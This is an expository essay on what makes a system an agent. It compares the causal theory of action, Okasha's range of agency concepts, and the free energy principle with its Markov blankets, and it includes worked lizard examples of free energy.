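# What makes a system an agent: free-energy and gradualist accounts, and whether tools can be agents

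## What does it mean to call something an agent?

An agent is something that acts, rather than something that things merely happen to. A person crossing a road is an agent, but a leaf blown across it is not. Philosophers have mostly worked from the human case, in which someone acts deliberately and can say why. Biologists and cognitive scientists now also apply the word to plants, cells and bacteria, and computer scientists apply it to thermostats and software. Supporters of the free energy principle, a mathematical account of how things persist, find a rudimentary agent even in a pendulum. Their critics reply that an agent must keep itself in existence, or must have goals of its own, and that machines do neither. The dispute matters most for artifacts. Few people would say that a hammer acts, but a device that regulates an engine or a program that plans a journey is harder to classify.

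### Acting and being moved

The English word "agent" originally had a much wider sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency*, its earliest known use is in an alchemical treatise of 1471, where an agent is a force that can act on matter. In this sense, vinegar is an agent when it curdles milk, and so is the sun when it burns someone's skin. Anything that causes anything would qualify, so this sense is little help in distinguishing agents from other things.

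Philosophers are interested in a narrower contrast, which Ferrero (2022), in *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Agency*, draws from ordinary experience. Being knocked to the ground by a gust of wind is something that happens to you, whereas getting up again is something you do. Your arm may move because of a spasm, because somebody else moves it, or because you raise it, and you are the agent of the movement only in the last case. During the spasm you are still an agent in the sense that you have the capacity to act, but you are not exercising it. Ludwig Wittgenstein turned the contrast into a puzzle by asking what is left of raising your arm if you subtract the fact that your arm goes up.

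Being active is not enough to make something an agent. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, a fire burning a log is active and the log is passive, but the fire does not act in the sense that ants building a nest do. A tradition going back at least to Plato and Aristotle also distinguishes what animals do from what people do intentionally, such as making a phone call or protesting against an injustice.

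People usually distinguish the ants from the fire by purpose. Something with a goal moves towards it, works around obstacles and stops when it arrives. But Ferrero notes that a physical system tending towards equilibrium can also seem to persist in this way, and we might not want to say that it is aiming at anything. We could exclude such systems by requiring an internal representation of the goal, or by looking for a stricter pattern in the behaviour itself. Ferrero leaves the choice open, and much of the disagreement about simple agents is about which of these tests to use.

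### The standard theory, and why it leaves out bacteria

The dominant view in recent philosophy goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe (1957) and Donald Davidson (1963). Both explain action in terms of intentional action, and intentional action in terms of reasons. Suppose a man flips a switch, turns on the light and thereby alerts a burglar he doesn't know is there. On Davidson's view, this is one event with three descriptions. It is an action because the man intended it under at least one of them, so alerting the burglar is something he did, though not intentionally.

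Davidson added the claim that a person acts for a reason when a desire for some end and a belief about how to reach it together cause a bodily movement. To paraphrase his argument, suppose Larry goes to the barber wanting both a haircut and a cream soda, which the barber also sells. Either desire would make sense of the trip, but in fact only the desire for a haircut explains it, and Davidson saw no way to account for the difference except that this desire caused Larry to go. Anscombe's writings became the basis of the main rival account, which distinguishes intentional action by a special kind of knowledge that agents have of what they are doing. Philosophers call Davidson's causal account the standard theory. Most of its defenders now add intentions to the list of causes, because someone who wants clean teeth and believes that dentists clean them will not go to a dentist until he intends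 to.

Davidson himself pointed out a gap in the causal theory. In his example, a climber wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. This thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His belief and desire have caused the movement they would justify, yet he has not acted. For a movement to be an action, then, mental states must cause it in the right way, and philosophers still disagree about what that way is. One popular proposal is that the agent's aim must keep guiding the movement as it happens, so that the movement would change if circumstances did. But guidance by feedback does not obviously require a mind, and many machines have some form of it.

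The more serious problem is that the theory demands too much of simple agents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, most of the theory's defenders require an agent to have states that represent the world as being a certain way, and to be able to combine those states in reasoning. A bacterium that swims towards oxygen does not believe that there is oxygen ahead, and its movement has a chemical explanation that involves no belief or desire. Davidson went further, holding that having beliefs requires the concept of belief, which in turn requires language. This appears to commit him to the view that no non-human animal ever acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy now calls scepticism about animal agency "moribund". Much of what people do out of habit also involves no deliberation, and it would be hard to understand how rational agents develop if infants and animals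 were not agents of some sort.

Defenders of the standard theory can answer that it was only ever a theory of intentional agency. That reply seems reasonable, but it leaves the bacterium without an account. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, complains that the whole tradition, by starting from intentional action, makes it difficult to say anything positive about more elementary forms of agency. Alvarez and Hyman (1998), in *Agents and Their Actions*, break with the tradition altogether, holding that there are inanimate agents and that some human actions are not intentional under any description.

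### Okasha's range of concepts

Samir Okasha, a philosopher of biology, thinks that writers on agency use at least four different concepts of it, ranging from very permissive to very strict.

In the most permissive sense, an agent is anything that behaves, meaning that the immediate cause of its activity is inside it. This sense relies on a distinction made by Fred Dretske. When a rat moves its paw towards a lever, the immediate cause of the movement is inside the rat, but when a scientist picks up the paw and moves it, the cause is outside. Cells divide and hearts beat, so both qualify as agents in this sense, and so do many machines. A species does not qualify, even though "the species went extinct" has an active verb, because extinction is only what has happened once all its members have died.

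The next kind of agent is the "intelligent agent" of computer science, which senses its surroundings and changes its behaviour in response. The standard example is a thermostat that switches on the heating below a set temperature. More complex ones keep track of where they have been, compare routes to a goal, or learn. Almost every organism meets this definition, as do many parts of organisms, such as the immune system.

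Economists have a different notion, the rational agent, whose choices maximise its utility, a number that measures how much it prefers each outcome. They mean this purely as a description of behaviour. If a creature that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, and meets a few similar conditions of consistency, then one can assign numbers to the options so that it always picks the option with the highest number. Where outcomes are uncertain, the number to maximise is expected utility:

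E(a) = Σ p(o given a) × U(o)

Here a is an action, o runs over its possible outcomes, p is the probability of an outcome if one takes the action, and U is the outcome's utility. In *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025) give the example of someone deciding whether to walk to campus or take the bus when the chance of rain is 0.8. Getting wet is worth −10 and exercise +5, so a wet walk has a utility of −5 and a dry one +5. The expected utility of walking is therefore (0.8 × −5) + (0.2 × 5) = −3, and she should take the bus if its expected utility is higher.

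People can use the same formula to mean very different things. In Adlam and colleagues' idealised picture of an agent's internal workings, the agent builds a model of the world, tries out each possible action on a copy of the model, and reliably carries out the best one. An economist requires only that an agent's choices be consistent, so a butterfly choosing a plant to lay its eggs on may count as an agent, whatever happens in its nervous system. Adlam and colleagues do not claim that theirs is the only correct notion of agency.

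The strictest concept in Okasha's range is the intentional agent of the standard theory, whose beliefs, desires and intentions cause what it does. The two intermediate concepts involve a norm, a standard by which the system can do well or badly. For example, a thermostat can fail to hold its temperature, and a chooser can be inconsistent. The minimal concept requires only an internal cause, so it sets no standard that a system could fail to meet.

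Okasha concludes that none of the four picks out what is special about organisms, since hearts and immune systems often qualify too. He suspects that what is missing is autonomy, which other theorists explain as self-producing organisation, meaning that the system makes and maintains its own parts. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) also use the term "minimal agency", but they include a requirement of this sort, so a thermostat is a minimal agent in Okasha's sense but not in theirs. The term can be used without ambiguity only in the loose sense that both uses share, which is the least demanding kind of agency and requires no consciousness, language or reflection.

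### Eight test cases

The accounts are easiest to compare on a fixed set of examples.

- A rock is the easy negative case. It moves when something moves it, and an account that makes it an agent has some explaining to do.
- A candle flame is harder, because its heat melts and vaporises the wax that feeds it, so that in a thin sense it keeps itself going.
- A pendulum swings back towards its lowest point whenever something pushes it away, which looks a little like pursuing a goal and may be nothing but physics.
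- The governor of a steam engine has weighted arms that swing outwards as the engine speeds up and partly close the steam valve. It responds to its surroundings and corrects errors, but engineers built it to do so.
- A hammer does nothing until someone picks it up. It is easy while it lies on the bench and less so in the carpenter's hand, where one may wonder whether it has become part of the agent.
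- A bacterium seeks out what it needs without believing anything. Some theorists ascribe agency to every organism, with or without a nervous system, while DiFrisco and Gawne, in *Biological agency*, dispute that evolutionary biology has any use for the idea.
- A person is the easy positive case, although sneezes and compulsions show that not everything a person's body does is plainly an action.
- An AI system, such as the software of a robot taxi that weighs routes by time, cost and comfort, can look like an agent at the demanding end of the range while lacking the metabolism that every bacterium has.

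### Three questions that people run together

Arguments about such cases often mix up three questions. The first is which conditions make something an agent, which might include an internal cause of movement, beliefs, or a body that maintains itself. The second is whether agency comes in degrees. The third is whether agency is a property of the system or only a way for an observer to describe it.

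Two accounts can both allow for degrees of agency and still disagree about what those degrees measure. Babcock and McShea (2024), in *Agency as Internal Control*, hold that agency is graded and that its degree is a fact about the system, which depends on the number and depth of the hierarchical structures inside it. Daniel Dennett takes an instrumentalist view, on which it is appropriate to ascribe beliefs and desires to a thing when doing so helps predict what it will do. Because predictions can be more or less successful, his view also leaves room for degrees, but they would measure how well a description works. Realists reply that the description is correct only if the system really has the right internal states.

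A biologist may say that a female rat kills a malformed pup because she does not want to waste resources on it. This may be good shorthand for why natural selection favoured the behaviour, even if the rat has no thoughts on the matter. Okasha therefore separates the claim that organisms are agents from the advice to treat them as if they were. The usefulness of this advice is at best weak evidence that organisms are agents.

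Made objects raise all of these issues, and also the question of whose purposes they serve. A tool is a made object that someone uses for their own purpose. A system's own purposes come from what it needs to exist, as a bacterium's pursuit of food does. Its assigned purposes are those a maker or user gives it. Holding an engine at a particular speed is an assigned purpose of a governor, because the mill owner wants that speed and the governor would be no worse off at another.

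This definition doesn't rule out a tool also being an agent. Whether a tool can be one depends on what agency requires, and Ferrero describes two views. On the first, agency is fundamentally the activity by which a living thing maintains itself, so a robot without a metabolism may be unable to have it. On the second, agency consists in having a psychology that causes what one does, so a machine with a sufficiently complex psychology could be an agent even if it doesn't maintain itself.

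## How does the free energy principle turn a persisting thing into an agent?

Supporters of the free energy principle would not choose between these two views, because they think self-maintenance already involves something like a psychology. They hold that we can describe anything that keeps itself going as having beliefs about its surroundings and acting on them. Karl Friston, the neuroscientist who proposed the principle, applied it to the brain and later extended it to living things in general. He first argued that any surviving organism must minimise a quantity called free energy, because a system that failed to do so would fall apart. In *Life as we know it*, Friston (2013) found this somewhat tautological and reversed it, arguing that any system that exists will appear to minimise free energy.

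In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) use the free energy principle to work out what things must do given that they exist. Many biological theories instead describe what things must do in order to exist. Friston and colleagues compare the principle with the principle of least action in physics, which physicists can use to calculate the path of a particular ball but which isn't a method for throwing one. They accept that no observation could falsify the free energy principle itself, because it is mathematics, although a model of a particular animal could be wrong. It therefore matters which steps of the argument only define a term, which are theorems that need assumptions, and which are interpretations that we could decline.

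### Persistence and surprisal

The molecules of a fish could be arranged in a vast number of ways, most of which would not make a fish. While the fish lasts, its molecules take only a few of these arrangements. *From cognitivism to autopoiesis* treats this as the basic fact about organisms and equates living with revisiting certain characteristic states.

To make the idea precise, Friston and colleagues start from an equation that physicists use for systems with some randomness in them:

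dx/dt = f(x) + ω

Here x is the state of the whole system, the values of all the variables that describe it. The flow, f(x), is the way the state tends to change, and ω stands for random fluctuations. They then assume that the system has a steady state, in which x keeps changing but the probability p(x) of finding the system in any particular state stays the same. In 2013 Friston assumed ergodicity, which means that p(x) is also the share of time the system spends in x over the long run.

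The surprisal of a state is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, −ln p(x), measured in nats. A state with a probability of 0.5 has a surprisal of about 0.69 nats, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a surprisal of about 4.6. A fish on dry land has high surprisal because fish are rarely there, whether or not the fish feels surprised. The average surprisal over time is the entropy, which is low when a system spends nearly all its time in a few states. So saying that a persisting thing has low average surprisal is close to repeating that it keeps to a limited set of states.

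A less obvious result concerns the flow. If there is a steady state, then, leaving out a correction term, the flow must have the form

f(x) = Q∇ℑ(x) − Γ∇ℑ(x)

where ℑ(x) is the surprisal, ∇ℑ(x) is the direction in which it rises fastest, and Γ measures the size of the random fluctuations. The part with Γ moves the system towards states of lower surprisal. The part with Q moves it around among states of equal surprisal. In terms of probability, Friston compares the combined motion to walking up a mountain by a winding path.

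This is a theorem if we assume a steady state, and it applies to non-living things too. If somebody keeps shaking a bowl with a marble in it, the marble spends most of its time near the bottom, so the states there have the lowest surprisal. When a jolt sends the marble up the side, gravity brings it back down, and the bottom is probable only because this keeps happening. We could say that the marble acts to reduce its surprisal, but the equation only redescribes the marble's behaviour using probabilities that come from that behaviour. Ferrero raised this worry about physical systems that tend towards equilibrium.

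Picking out living things therefore requires something more. Friston and colleagues note that their equations apply at this stage to steady states of high or low entropy, and they later add low entropy as a condition to describe organisms. Friston had pointed out in 2013 that even low entropy isn't enough, because a petrified stone also has it. He suggested that organisms, unlike stones, move among their states while still returning to a limited number of them. He also conceded that no organism lasts forever, so they can be ergodic only for a certain time.

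### What separates a thing from its surroundings

To say that a thing persists, we have to say which part of the world is the thing. Friston does this with a Markov blanket, a term from the study of networks of variables. A Markov blanket is a set of variables which, once known, make the inside of a system statistically independent of the outside. If μ stands for the internal states, η for the external states and b for the blanket, then

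p(μ, η | b) = p(μ | b) × p(η | b)

where the vertical bar means "given". Anyone who already knows the state of the blanket can learn nothing more about the outside by examining the inside.

*The Markov blankets of life* (Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with seven variables. The blanket of variable 5 contains all the others except variable 1. Variables 2 and 3 influence variable 5, which in turn influences variables 6 and 7. Variable 4 helps to determine what happens to the variables that 5 influences. It has to be included because two causes of the same effect become informative about each other once we know the effect. If the grass is wet, for instance, learning that it hasn't rained makes it more likely that somebody watered it.

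Friston divides the blanket into sensory states and active states. External states directly influence the sensory states but not the active or internal ones. Internal states directly influence the active states but not the sensory or external ones. He suggests that in a cell, the surface membrane could provide the sensory states and the protein filaments beneath it the active states. The surroundings would then affect the inside of the cell only through the membrane.

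In *A Free Energy Principle for a Particular Physics* (2019), Friston assumes that for something to exist, it must have internal states that can be separated statistically from external ones. Friston and colleagues likewise treat the absence of direct influence between inside and outside as necessary and sufficient for a thing to exist. This definition doesn't always match what people ordinarily call things. In 2013 Friston held that a candle flame cannot have a Markov blanket, because gas streaming from its surface destroys any pattern of molecular interactions almost at once. Yet we readily say that the same flame has been burning all evening.

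The definition is otherwise broad. An animal has a blanket, and so do its organs, their cells and the nuclei of those cells. Friston thought there were probably uncountably many blankets in the universe. In the 2019 monograph, he uses this nesting to avoid saying what the smallest things are. The states of a thing at one scale are mixtures of the blanket states of smaller things, which have still smaller things inside them. He describes the monograph's introductory physics as "not rigorous" but enough to convey the ideas.

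Whether a given system has a blanket is a further question. Friston argued in 2013 that blankets are almost inevitable where forces act only over short distances, because whatever lies between two distant regions will screen them off from each other. *On Bayesian mechanics* defends a later version of the claim, in which the probability of finding a blanket approaches one as systems of a very general kind grow larger. Both claims are mathematical and depend on assumptions about how a system's parts interact, and critics have disputed them.

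### How internal states become beliefs

The inside and the outside of a thing are independent once we know the state of the blanket, but they may well be correlated if we don't. Each sensory state s has a most likely internal state and a probability distribution over external states given s, p(η | s). Friston and colleagues use the correlation to pair the two, and treat the internal state as encoding the distribution. They write the encoded distribution as q(η) and call it a Bayesian belief.

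This requires so little that even a mercury thermometer qualifies. Each height of the mercury corresponds to a distribution over room temperatures, and someone who knew the pairing could work out from the mercury how likely each temperature was. In that sense, the mercury encodes a belief about the room. Friston and colleagues openly define q by stipulation. Whether the pairing exists is a mathematical question that depends on certain conditions, but calling one side of it a belief is an interpretation.

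The interpretation doesn't require the system to contain anything like a picture of its environment. Kirchhoff and colleagues say that an organism is itself a model of its surroundings. On their view, a fish's physiology can count as a model of the water, because what happens in the fish depends on how the water behaves. Unlike the beliefs in Davidson's theory of action, Bayesian beliefs of this sort don't require concepts or language.

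### Free energy in a worked example

Variational free energy, F, adds together surprisal and a measure of how far the current beliefs are from the correct ones:

F = −ln p(s) + KL(q(η) ‖ p(η | s))

The first term is the surprisal of the sensory state s. The probability of s comes from a generative model, a probability model of how hidden causes produce observations. The model consists of a prior, p(η), which is the probability of each external state before any observation, and a likelihood, p(s | η), which is the probability of the observation given each external state. The posterior, p(η | s), is the probability one should assign to each external state after the observation. By Bayes' rule, it equals p(s | η) × p(η) / p(s).

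KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Where the external states form a list, it is

KL(q(η) ‖ p(η | s)) = Σ q(η) × ln[q(η) / p(η | s)]

with the sum running over every external state. It is zero when q equals the posterior and positive otherwise, so free energy can never be less than surprisal. In the full derivation, the surprisal also covers the active and internal states, but the simpler formula is enough to see how belief and action each contribute. The name comes from a similar formula in physics, though the quantity is a different one. The entropy that appears in F when one rearranges the formula is the entropy of beliefs about the outside, and not that of the system's internal states.

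Suppose a lizard's model gives a prior probability of 0.9 to being in a warm place and 0.1 to being in a cold one. Its temperature sensor is right 80% of the time and now reads "cold". The probability of this reading is (0.9 × 0.2) + (0.1 × 0.8) = 0.26, so its surprisal is −ln 0.26, or 1.35 nats. The posterior probability of warm is 0.18/0.26, or about 0.69, and that of cold is about 0.31. The lizard is still probably somewhere warm, because a wrong reading in a warm place is more likely than a correct reading in a cold one.

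If the lizard's beliefs stay at the prior, the divergence is 0.12 and F is 1.47. If they change to match the posterior, the divergence falls to zero and F falls to 1.35. Changing its beliefs further can't lower F, because the surprisal depends only on the reading and the model. But the lizard can lower the surprisal by moving to a sunny rock. If the sensor then reads "warm", the probability of the reading is 0.74 and the surprisal is 0.30.

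| Situation | Surprisal | Divergence | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor reads "cold", beliefs still at the prior | 1.35 | 0.12 | 1.47 |
| Sensor reads "cold", beliefs updated | 1.35 | 0 | 1.35 |
| Sensor reads "warm", beliefs left over from the "cold" reading | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| Sensor reads "warm", beliefs updated | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |

Active inference means lowering free energy in both of these ways, by changing beliefs and by acting to change what one senses. Kirchhoff and colleagues identify changing beliefs with perception, and hold that it can reduce only the divergence. Action can change the divergence as well as the surprisal, although they say it can change only the surprisal. A new reading brings a new posterior, so beliefs that were correct before the lizard moved are wrong afterwards until it updates them.

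The prior in this example represents what the lizard expects and also serves as what it wants, since the lizard moves because its model makes warmth probable. An animal with the opposite prior would find the "cold" reading unsurprising, at 0.30 nats, and could stay where it was. To explain how such a prior might arise, Kirchhoff and colleagues describe a creature that cannot swim. With no expectations about water, it might enter a river and drown. After some generations of natural selection, its relatives would avoid the bank, as if they expected creatures like themselves not to be in water.

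Unlike the systems in Friston and colleagues' derivation, the lizard had beliefs that could be wrong, and updating them corrected the error. In the derivation, q equals the posterior by definition, so the divergence is always zero and free energy is equal to surprisal. The result that internal and active states tend to flow down the gradients of free energy therefore restates the earlier theorem about surprisal. Friston and colleagues contrast this with statistics, where the data are fixed and only the divergence can shrink. They ask whether the talk of inference might be "just teleological window-dressing".

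Friston and colleagues answer that their account goes beyond an "as if" description, because the most likely paths of the internal and active states are also the paths that a Bayesian filter would take. Engineers use such filters to estimate a hidden quantity, such as the position of a vehicle, from noisy measurements. The match with a filter does make the comparison with inference more exact, though it requires further assumptions, including smooth random fluctuations and an approximation that generally holds only over short times. But two processes can follow the same equation without being the same kind of process, so we can accept the result and still doubt that the system is inferring anything.

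### The primordial soup

Friston's 2013 paper also describes a computer simulation of what he calls a primordial soup, made up of 128 subsystems that can be thought of as large molecules. Each has a position, a velocity and three "electrochemical" states that vary chaotically according to the Lorenz equations. The subsystems influence each other's electrochemical states only within a distance of one unit. They repel each other strongly when very close, and attract each other more weakly when their electrochemical states are synchronised. Friston added friction and a pull towards the centre to keep the subsystems close enough to interact. He also gave them different speeds and prevented a randomly chosen third from influencing others electrochemically.

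Under most settings, the soup settled after about 1,000 simulated seconds into a cluster whose members kept gently jostling each other. Under other settings, it resembled a gas or a crystal, or violent encounters stopped it from settling down.

To find a blanket in a run of 2,048 seconds, Friston recorded which subsystems had been coupled at any point in the last 256 seconds. He put the results in a matrix A, with a 1 wherever one subsystem could influence another, and calculated

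B = A + Aᵀ + AᵀA

where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns exchanged. The terms pick out, in order, the subsystems that a given subsystem influences, those that influence it, and those that influence the same subsystems as it does. The principal eigenvector of B then gives each subsystem a score for how far it belongs to the most interconnected cluster. Friston took the eight with the highest scores as internal, used B to find their blanket, and divided the blanket into sensory and active parts according to whether the outside influenced them.

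The internal subsystems lay close together with the blanket around them, and the active subsystems supported the sensory ones. This arrangement reminded Friston of a cell with its internal skeleton. He admits that the closeness is unsurprising, because he chose the eight internal subsystems for being highly interconnected, and only neighbours interact in the soup.

Friston then tested whether the electrochemical activity of the internal subsystems could predict how the external ones moved. For comparison, he repeated the analysis with the external movements reversed in time, which breaks any real link between inside and outside. Five of the 82 external subsystems had a stronger statistical link to the inside than any did in the reversed version, and he puts the probability of this by chance at 0.00052. The internal activity best predicted the movement of the subsystem farthest from the internal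 cluster.

Finally, he damaged the cluster by stopping the active, sensory or internal subsystems from influencing their neighbours' electrochemical states. The undamaged cluster kept its shape for the next 512 seconds, but it broke up after each kind of damage. When the internal subsystems could no longer influence each other, they drifted out through the blanket.

Friston concluded that life, in the sense of biological self-organisation, is an inevitable property of any ergodic system with a Markov blanket. The simulation gives this only limited support. The prediction test shows that the inside and the outside were correlated, much as two pendulum clocks hung from the same beam fall into step, and Friston grants that one can still ask whether the internal states predicted the outside events or helped cause them. The damage test is also hard to read as evidence of inference. Attraction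 in the soup depends on electrochemical states being in step, so cutting the electrochemical influences would probably loosen the cluster whether or not anything in it was inferring. *The anticipating brain is not a scientist* argues that, across the simulation as a whole, what Friston calls inference is a natural consequence of Newtonian and electrochemical interactions. Friston offers the soup only as a proof of principle, a long way from explaining complex cells.

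### Is it the same blanket from one moment to the next?

Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, argues that Friston's simulation doesn't show that an entity persists, because the method gives no reason to regard the entity at one moment as the same one that was there the moment before. The method calculates a blanket for each moment from the interactions just before it. It always takes the eight highest-scoring subsystems as the inside, a number Biehl calls arbitrary, so it finds exactly one entity in the soup at every moment.

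Suppose the connections within one group of eight gradually weaken while those within another group grow stronger. Once the new group's scores overtake the old one's, all the internal states jump to a different part of the soup. The method would treat this as a single blanket continuing through time, although most of us would say that one thing had fallen apart and another had formed. Biehl adds that extending the method to several blankets would not settle what happens when they collide.

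The objection is serious because the argument starts from things that persist. If we can't say that today's blanket belongs to the same thing as yesterday's, we can't say that the thing has returned to its usual states, or that one agent performed a series of actions. A supporter might reply that Friston expects the connections that make up a blanket to change slowly, which would rule out sudden jumps. That seems a reasonable start, but we would still have to decide how much change a thing can survive. A living cell replaces its molecules too, so we can't require a thing to keep the same parts.

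Biehl proposes examining whole patterns that extend through space and time instead of matching up snapshots. A pattern counts as an entity if every part of it makes every other part more probable. He accepts that soap bubbles would pass this test for being an entity, and says that a definition of an agent must add action, perception and goals.

The more recent *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) lets an object's boundary move. Its algorithms separate the way the boundary changes over time from the object's typical exchanges with its environment. It describes whole paths through time, as Biehl thought necessary, and defines types of object by what passes across their blankets. This should make it easier to follow a thing whose parts change. But two bacteria might have the same typical exchanges with their surroundings, so belonging to the same type is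 not enough to make things the same individual.

### From blanket to agent

The last step depends on the Bayesian meaning of "evidence". The evidence for a model is the probability that the model assigns to the data, and surprisal is the negative logarithm of that probability. So an organism that lowers the surprisal of its sensations raises the evidence for its model. If the organism is itself the model, as Kirchhoff and colleagues hold, it gathers evidence for its own existence by lowering its surprisal, which supporters call self-evidencing. In Kirchhoff and colleagues' example, a spider that catches flies in its web secures evidence that it is a fly-eating creature.

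On this basis, Kirchhoff and colleagues say that we can think of any system with a Markov blanket as a rudimentary, or possibly sophisticated, "agent" that optimises the evidence for its own existence. They put "agent" in quotation marks and call the step a teleological interpretation, meaning one in terms of purposes, so by their own account it is not a theorem. Friston was even more cautious in 2013, when he wrote that systems "appear" to minimise free energy and to maintain themselves, and called the resulting self-regulation "as illusory as the free energy minimization upon which it rests".

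The mathematics supports one fairly weak kind of agency. External states do not directly influence a system's active states, so the immediate causes of its activity lie inside it or at its boundary. This comes close to the most permissive of Okasha's concepts of agency, which requires only that the activity have an internal cause.

It is harder to show that such a system is an agent trying to do something, because trying implies that it could fail. The probabilities in the theorem come from what the system does over the long run, so whatever it usually does has low surprisal. For an animal that spent most of its life ill, illness would have low surprisal. The animal would be doing badly compared with healthy members of its species, but that standard would come from biology, not from the existence of a Markov blanket.

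The mathematics is also the same for both sides of a blanket. Friston and colleagues observe that one could swap the labels "internal" and "external", along with "sensory" and "active", and describe the outside as tracking the inside. If this sort of tracking made a bacterium an agent, it would seem to make the pond around it an agent as well, with beliefs about the bacterium. A supporter could point to further differences between the two, such as the way a bacterium maintains its own boundary, but then those differences would explain why the bacterium is an agent and the pond is not.

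It is also unclear whether the argument covers every system with a blanket. In the 2022 version, the direct form of the derivation requires internal states and active states each to outnumber sensory states. Friston and colleagues conclude that the principle applies to large things with fairly rich internal dynamics. Kirchhoff and colleagues, however, extend active inference to a pair of pendulums hanging from a movable beam. They call this "mere" active inference and distinguish it from the "adaptive" kind found in organisms that can compare possible futures.

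## Are rocks, pendulums and people agents in the same sense?

If two pendulums on a movable beam engage in active inference, then saying that a person does so tells us little about what makes the person an agent. Kirchhoff and colleagues ask whether an account this broad might be "explanatorily empty" about autonomy, by which they mean a system's capacity to regulate itself and change its relation to its surroundings. Supporters of the free energy principle have responded by dividing things with Markov blankets into kinds. Some of these divisions group rocks with people, and those that separate them mostly depend on something supporters have added to the principle.

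### The pebble and the pond

van Es and Kirchhoff (2021), in *Between pebbles and organisms*, set out the worry using a pebble. We could treat the molecules at its surface as sensory states, those just beneath as active states, and the rest as internal states. Pressure and temperature affect the surface, and the pebble affects its surroundings by releasing heat. It also persists, often for longer than any organism. So if we can describe anything that persists behind a Markov blanket as minimising free energy, and therefore as performing Bayesian inference, we can describe a pebble in that way too.

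One reply is that a pebble's internal states hardly vary. Friston's 2019 monograph uses information length, which roughly measures how much a system's internal states vary. A pebble has a low information length, but a shingle beach has a higher one because it contains many pebbles that respond differently to waves and weather. Van Es and Kirchhoff imagine increasingly complex non-living systems, until their information length resembles that of a bacterium. They object that this makes the difference between living and non-living systems one of degree, when they want one of kind. Gradualists can accept a difference of degree, but they should be troubled if a big enough beach counted as more of an agent than a bacterium.

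It is also unclear which side of a blanket is responsible for a thing's persistence. Van Es and Kirchhoff illustrate the principle with an egg-and-spoon race in which the egg is the system, the spoon provides its sensory states and the runner is its environment. The influences on the egg stay within narrow limits while it stays in the spoon. But the runner keeps it there, so the egg's low surprisal is not evidence that the egg is doing anything.

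This is related to the symmetry problem, which is that swapping the labels "internal" and "external" makes the pond an agent with beliefs about the bacterium. The swap isn't a problem for the pendulums, since Kirchhoff and colleagues accept that each is a model of the other. But a good account of agency has to rule out both the pond and the pebble as agents.

### Pendulums that cannot choose their beam

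The pendulums take their name from Christiaan Huygens, who noticed their synchrony in the seventeenth century. According to Kirchhoff and colleagues, the beam is their Markov blanket, and if we hold it still the pendulums no longer synchronise. While the beam can move, the pendulums have high mutual information, which measures how far two things are from being statistically independent:

I(X; Y) = KL(p(x, y) ‖ p(x) × p(y))

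Here x and y are the states of the two pendulums. Their mutual information is zero if they are independent, and high if you could work out one pendulum's state from the other's. Kirchhoff and colleagues conclude that the pendulums infer each other, and call this mere active inference. But a footprint also has high mutual information with the foot that made it, and we don't think the footprint infers the foot. Mutual information measures how much an observer could infer about one pendulum from the other, so it doesn't settle whether either pendulum is inferring anything.

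Adaptive active inference also requires a generative model with temporal depth, meaning one that covers what would happen later if the system acted in one way or another. Kirchhoff and colleagues imagine pendulums that could jump from beam to beam. These pendulums would need such a model to look for beams whose tiny movements revealed the presence of other pendulums.

Kirchhoff and colleagues say that ordinary pendulums are not autonomous because their motion is a Markov chain, a sequence in which knowing the past doesn't help us predict the future once we know the present state. They think that organisms, in contrast, depend on what happens over many timescales.

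This argument doesn't work, because whether something is a Markov chain depends on what we include in its state. A pendulum is a Markov chain if we record both its position and its velocity, but not if we record only its position, since a pendulum at a given point could be swinging either way. Similarly, a woman's childhood affects what she does today only through the traces it has left in her and her surroundings. If we include all those traces in the present state, she and her surroundings form a Markov chain too. The equation behind the free energy principle describes such a chain whenever the fluctuations at each moment are independent of earlier ones. If being part of a Markov chain ruled out autonomy, organisms would not be autonomous either.

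Conditional independence is symmetric, although Kirchhoff and colleagues also say that it runs in only one direction in a Markov chain. If the past adds no information about the future once we know the present, then the future adds none about the past. Causal influence does run one way through time, but this is as true of people as of pendulums.

The claim that the pendulums are not autonomous may still be right. A better reason for it would be that a pendulum's present state, unlike a person's, includes nothing that corresponds to what would happen if it moved differently. A person's present state includes expectations about what would follow from different choices.

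### Comparing possible futures

For Kirchhoff and colleagues, an adaptive system selects the action with the least expected free energy. Variational free energy depends on what a system senses now, while expected free energy depends on what it would probably sense if it acted in a certain way. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, write it as an expected cost minus an expected gain in information. For a single future observation, the formula is

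G(a) = E[−ln p(s)] − E[KL(p(η | s, a) ‖ p(η | a))]

where a is a course of action and E stands for the average over the observations that the model predicts if the system takes it. The cost is high if a would lead to sensations that the model treats as improbable. The second term measures how much the observation would change the system's beliefs about external states.

In the lizard example, the penalty for each reading is its surprisal from before, 0.30 nats for "warm" and 1.35 nats for "cold". The sensor is as reliable as before, and the lizard can stay in the shade, move to a sunny rock or try an unfamiliar crevice.

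| Option | Chance that the place is warm | Expected cost | Expected information gain | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the shade | 0 | 1.14 | 0 | 1.14 |
| Try the crevice | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| Move to the sunny rock | 1 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.51 |

The lizard should go to the rock. It would learn nothing about the temperature there, because it is already certain that the rock is warm. If it couldn't reach the rock, it should try the crevice, because the crevice is probably more comfortable than the shade and the lizard would also learn something there. But the information term can be dangerous, because it gives the non-swimmer in Kirchhoff and colleagues' example a reason to enter the river.

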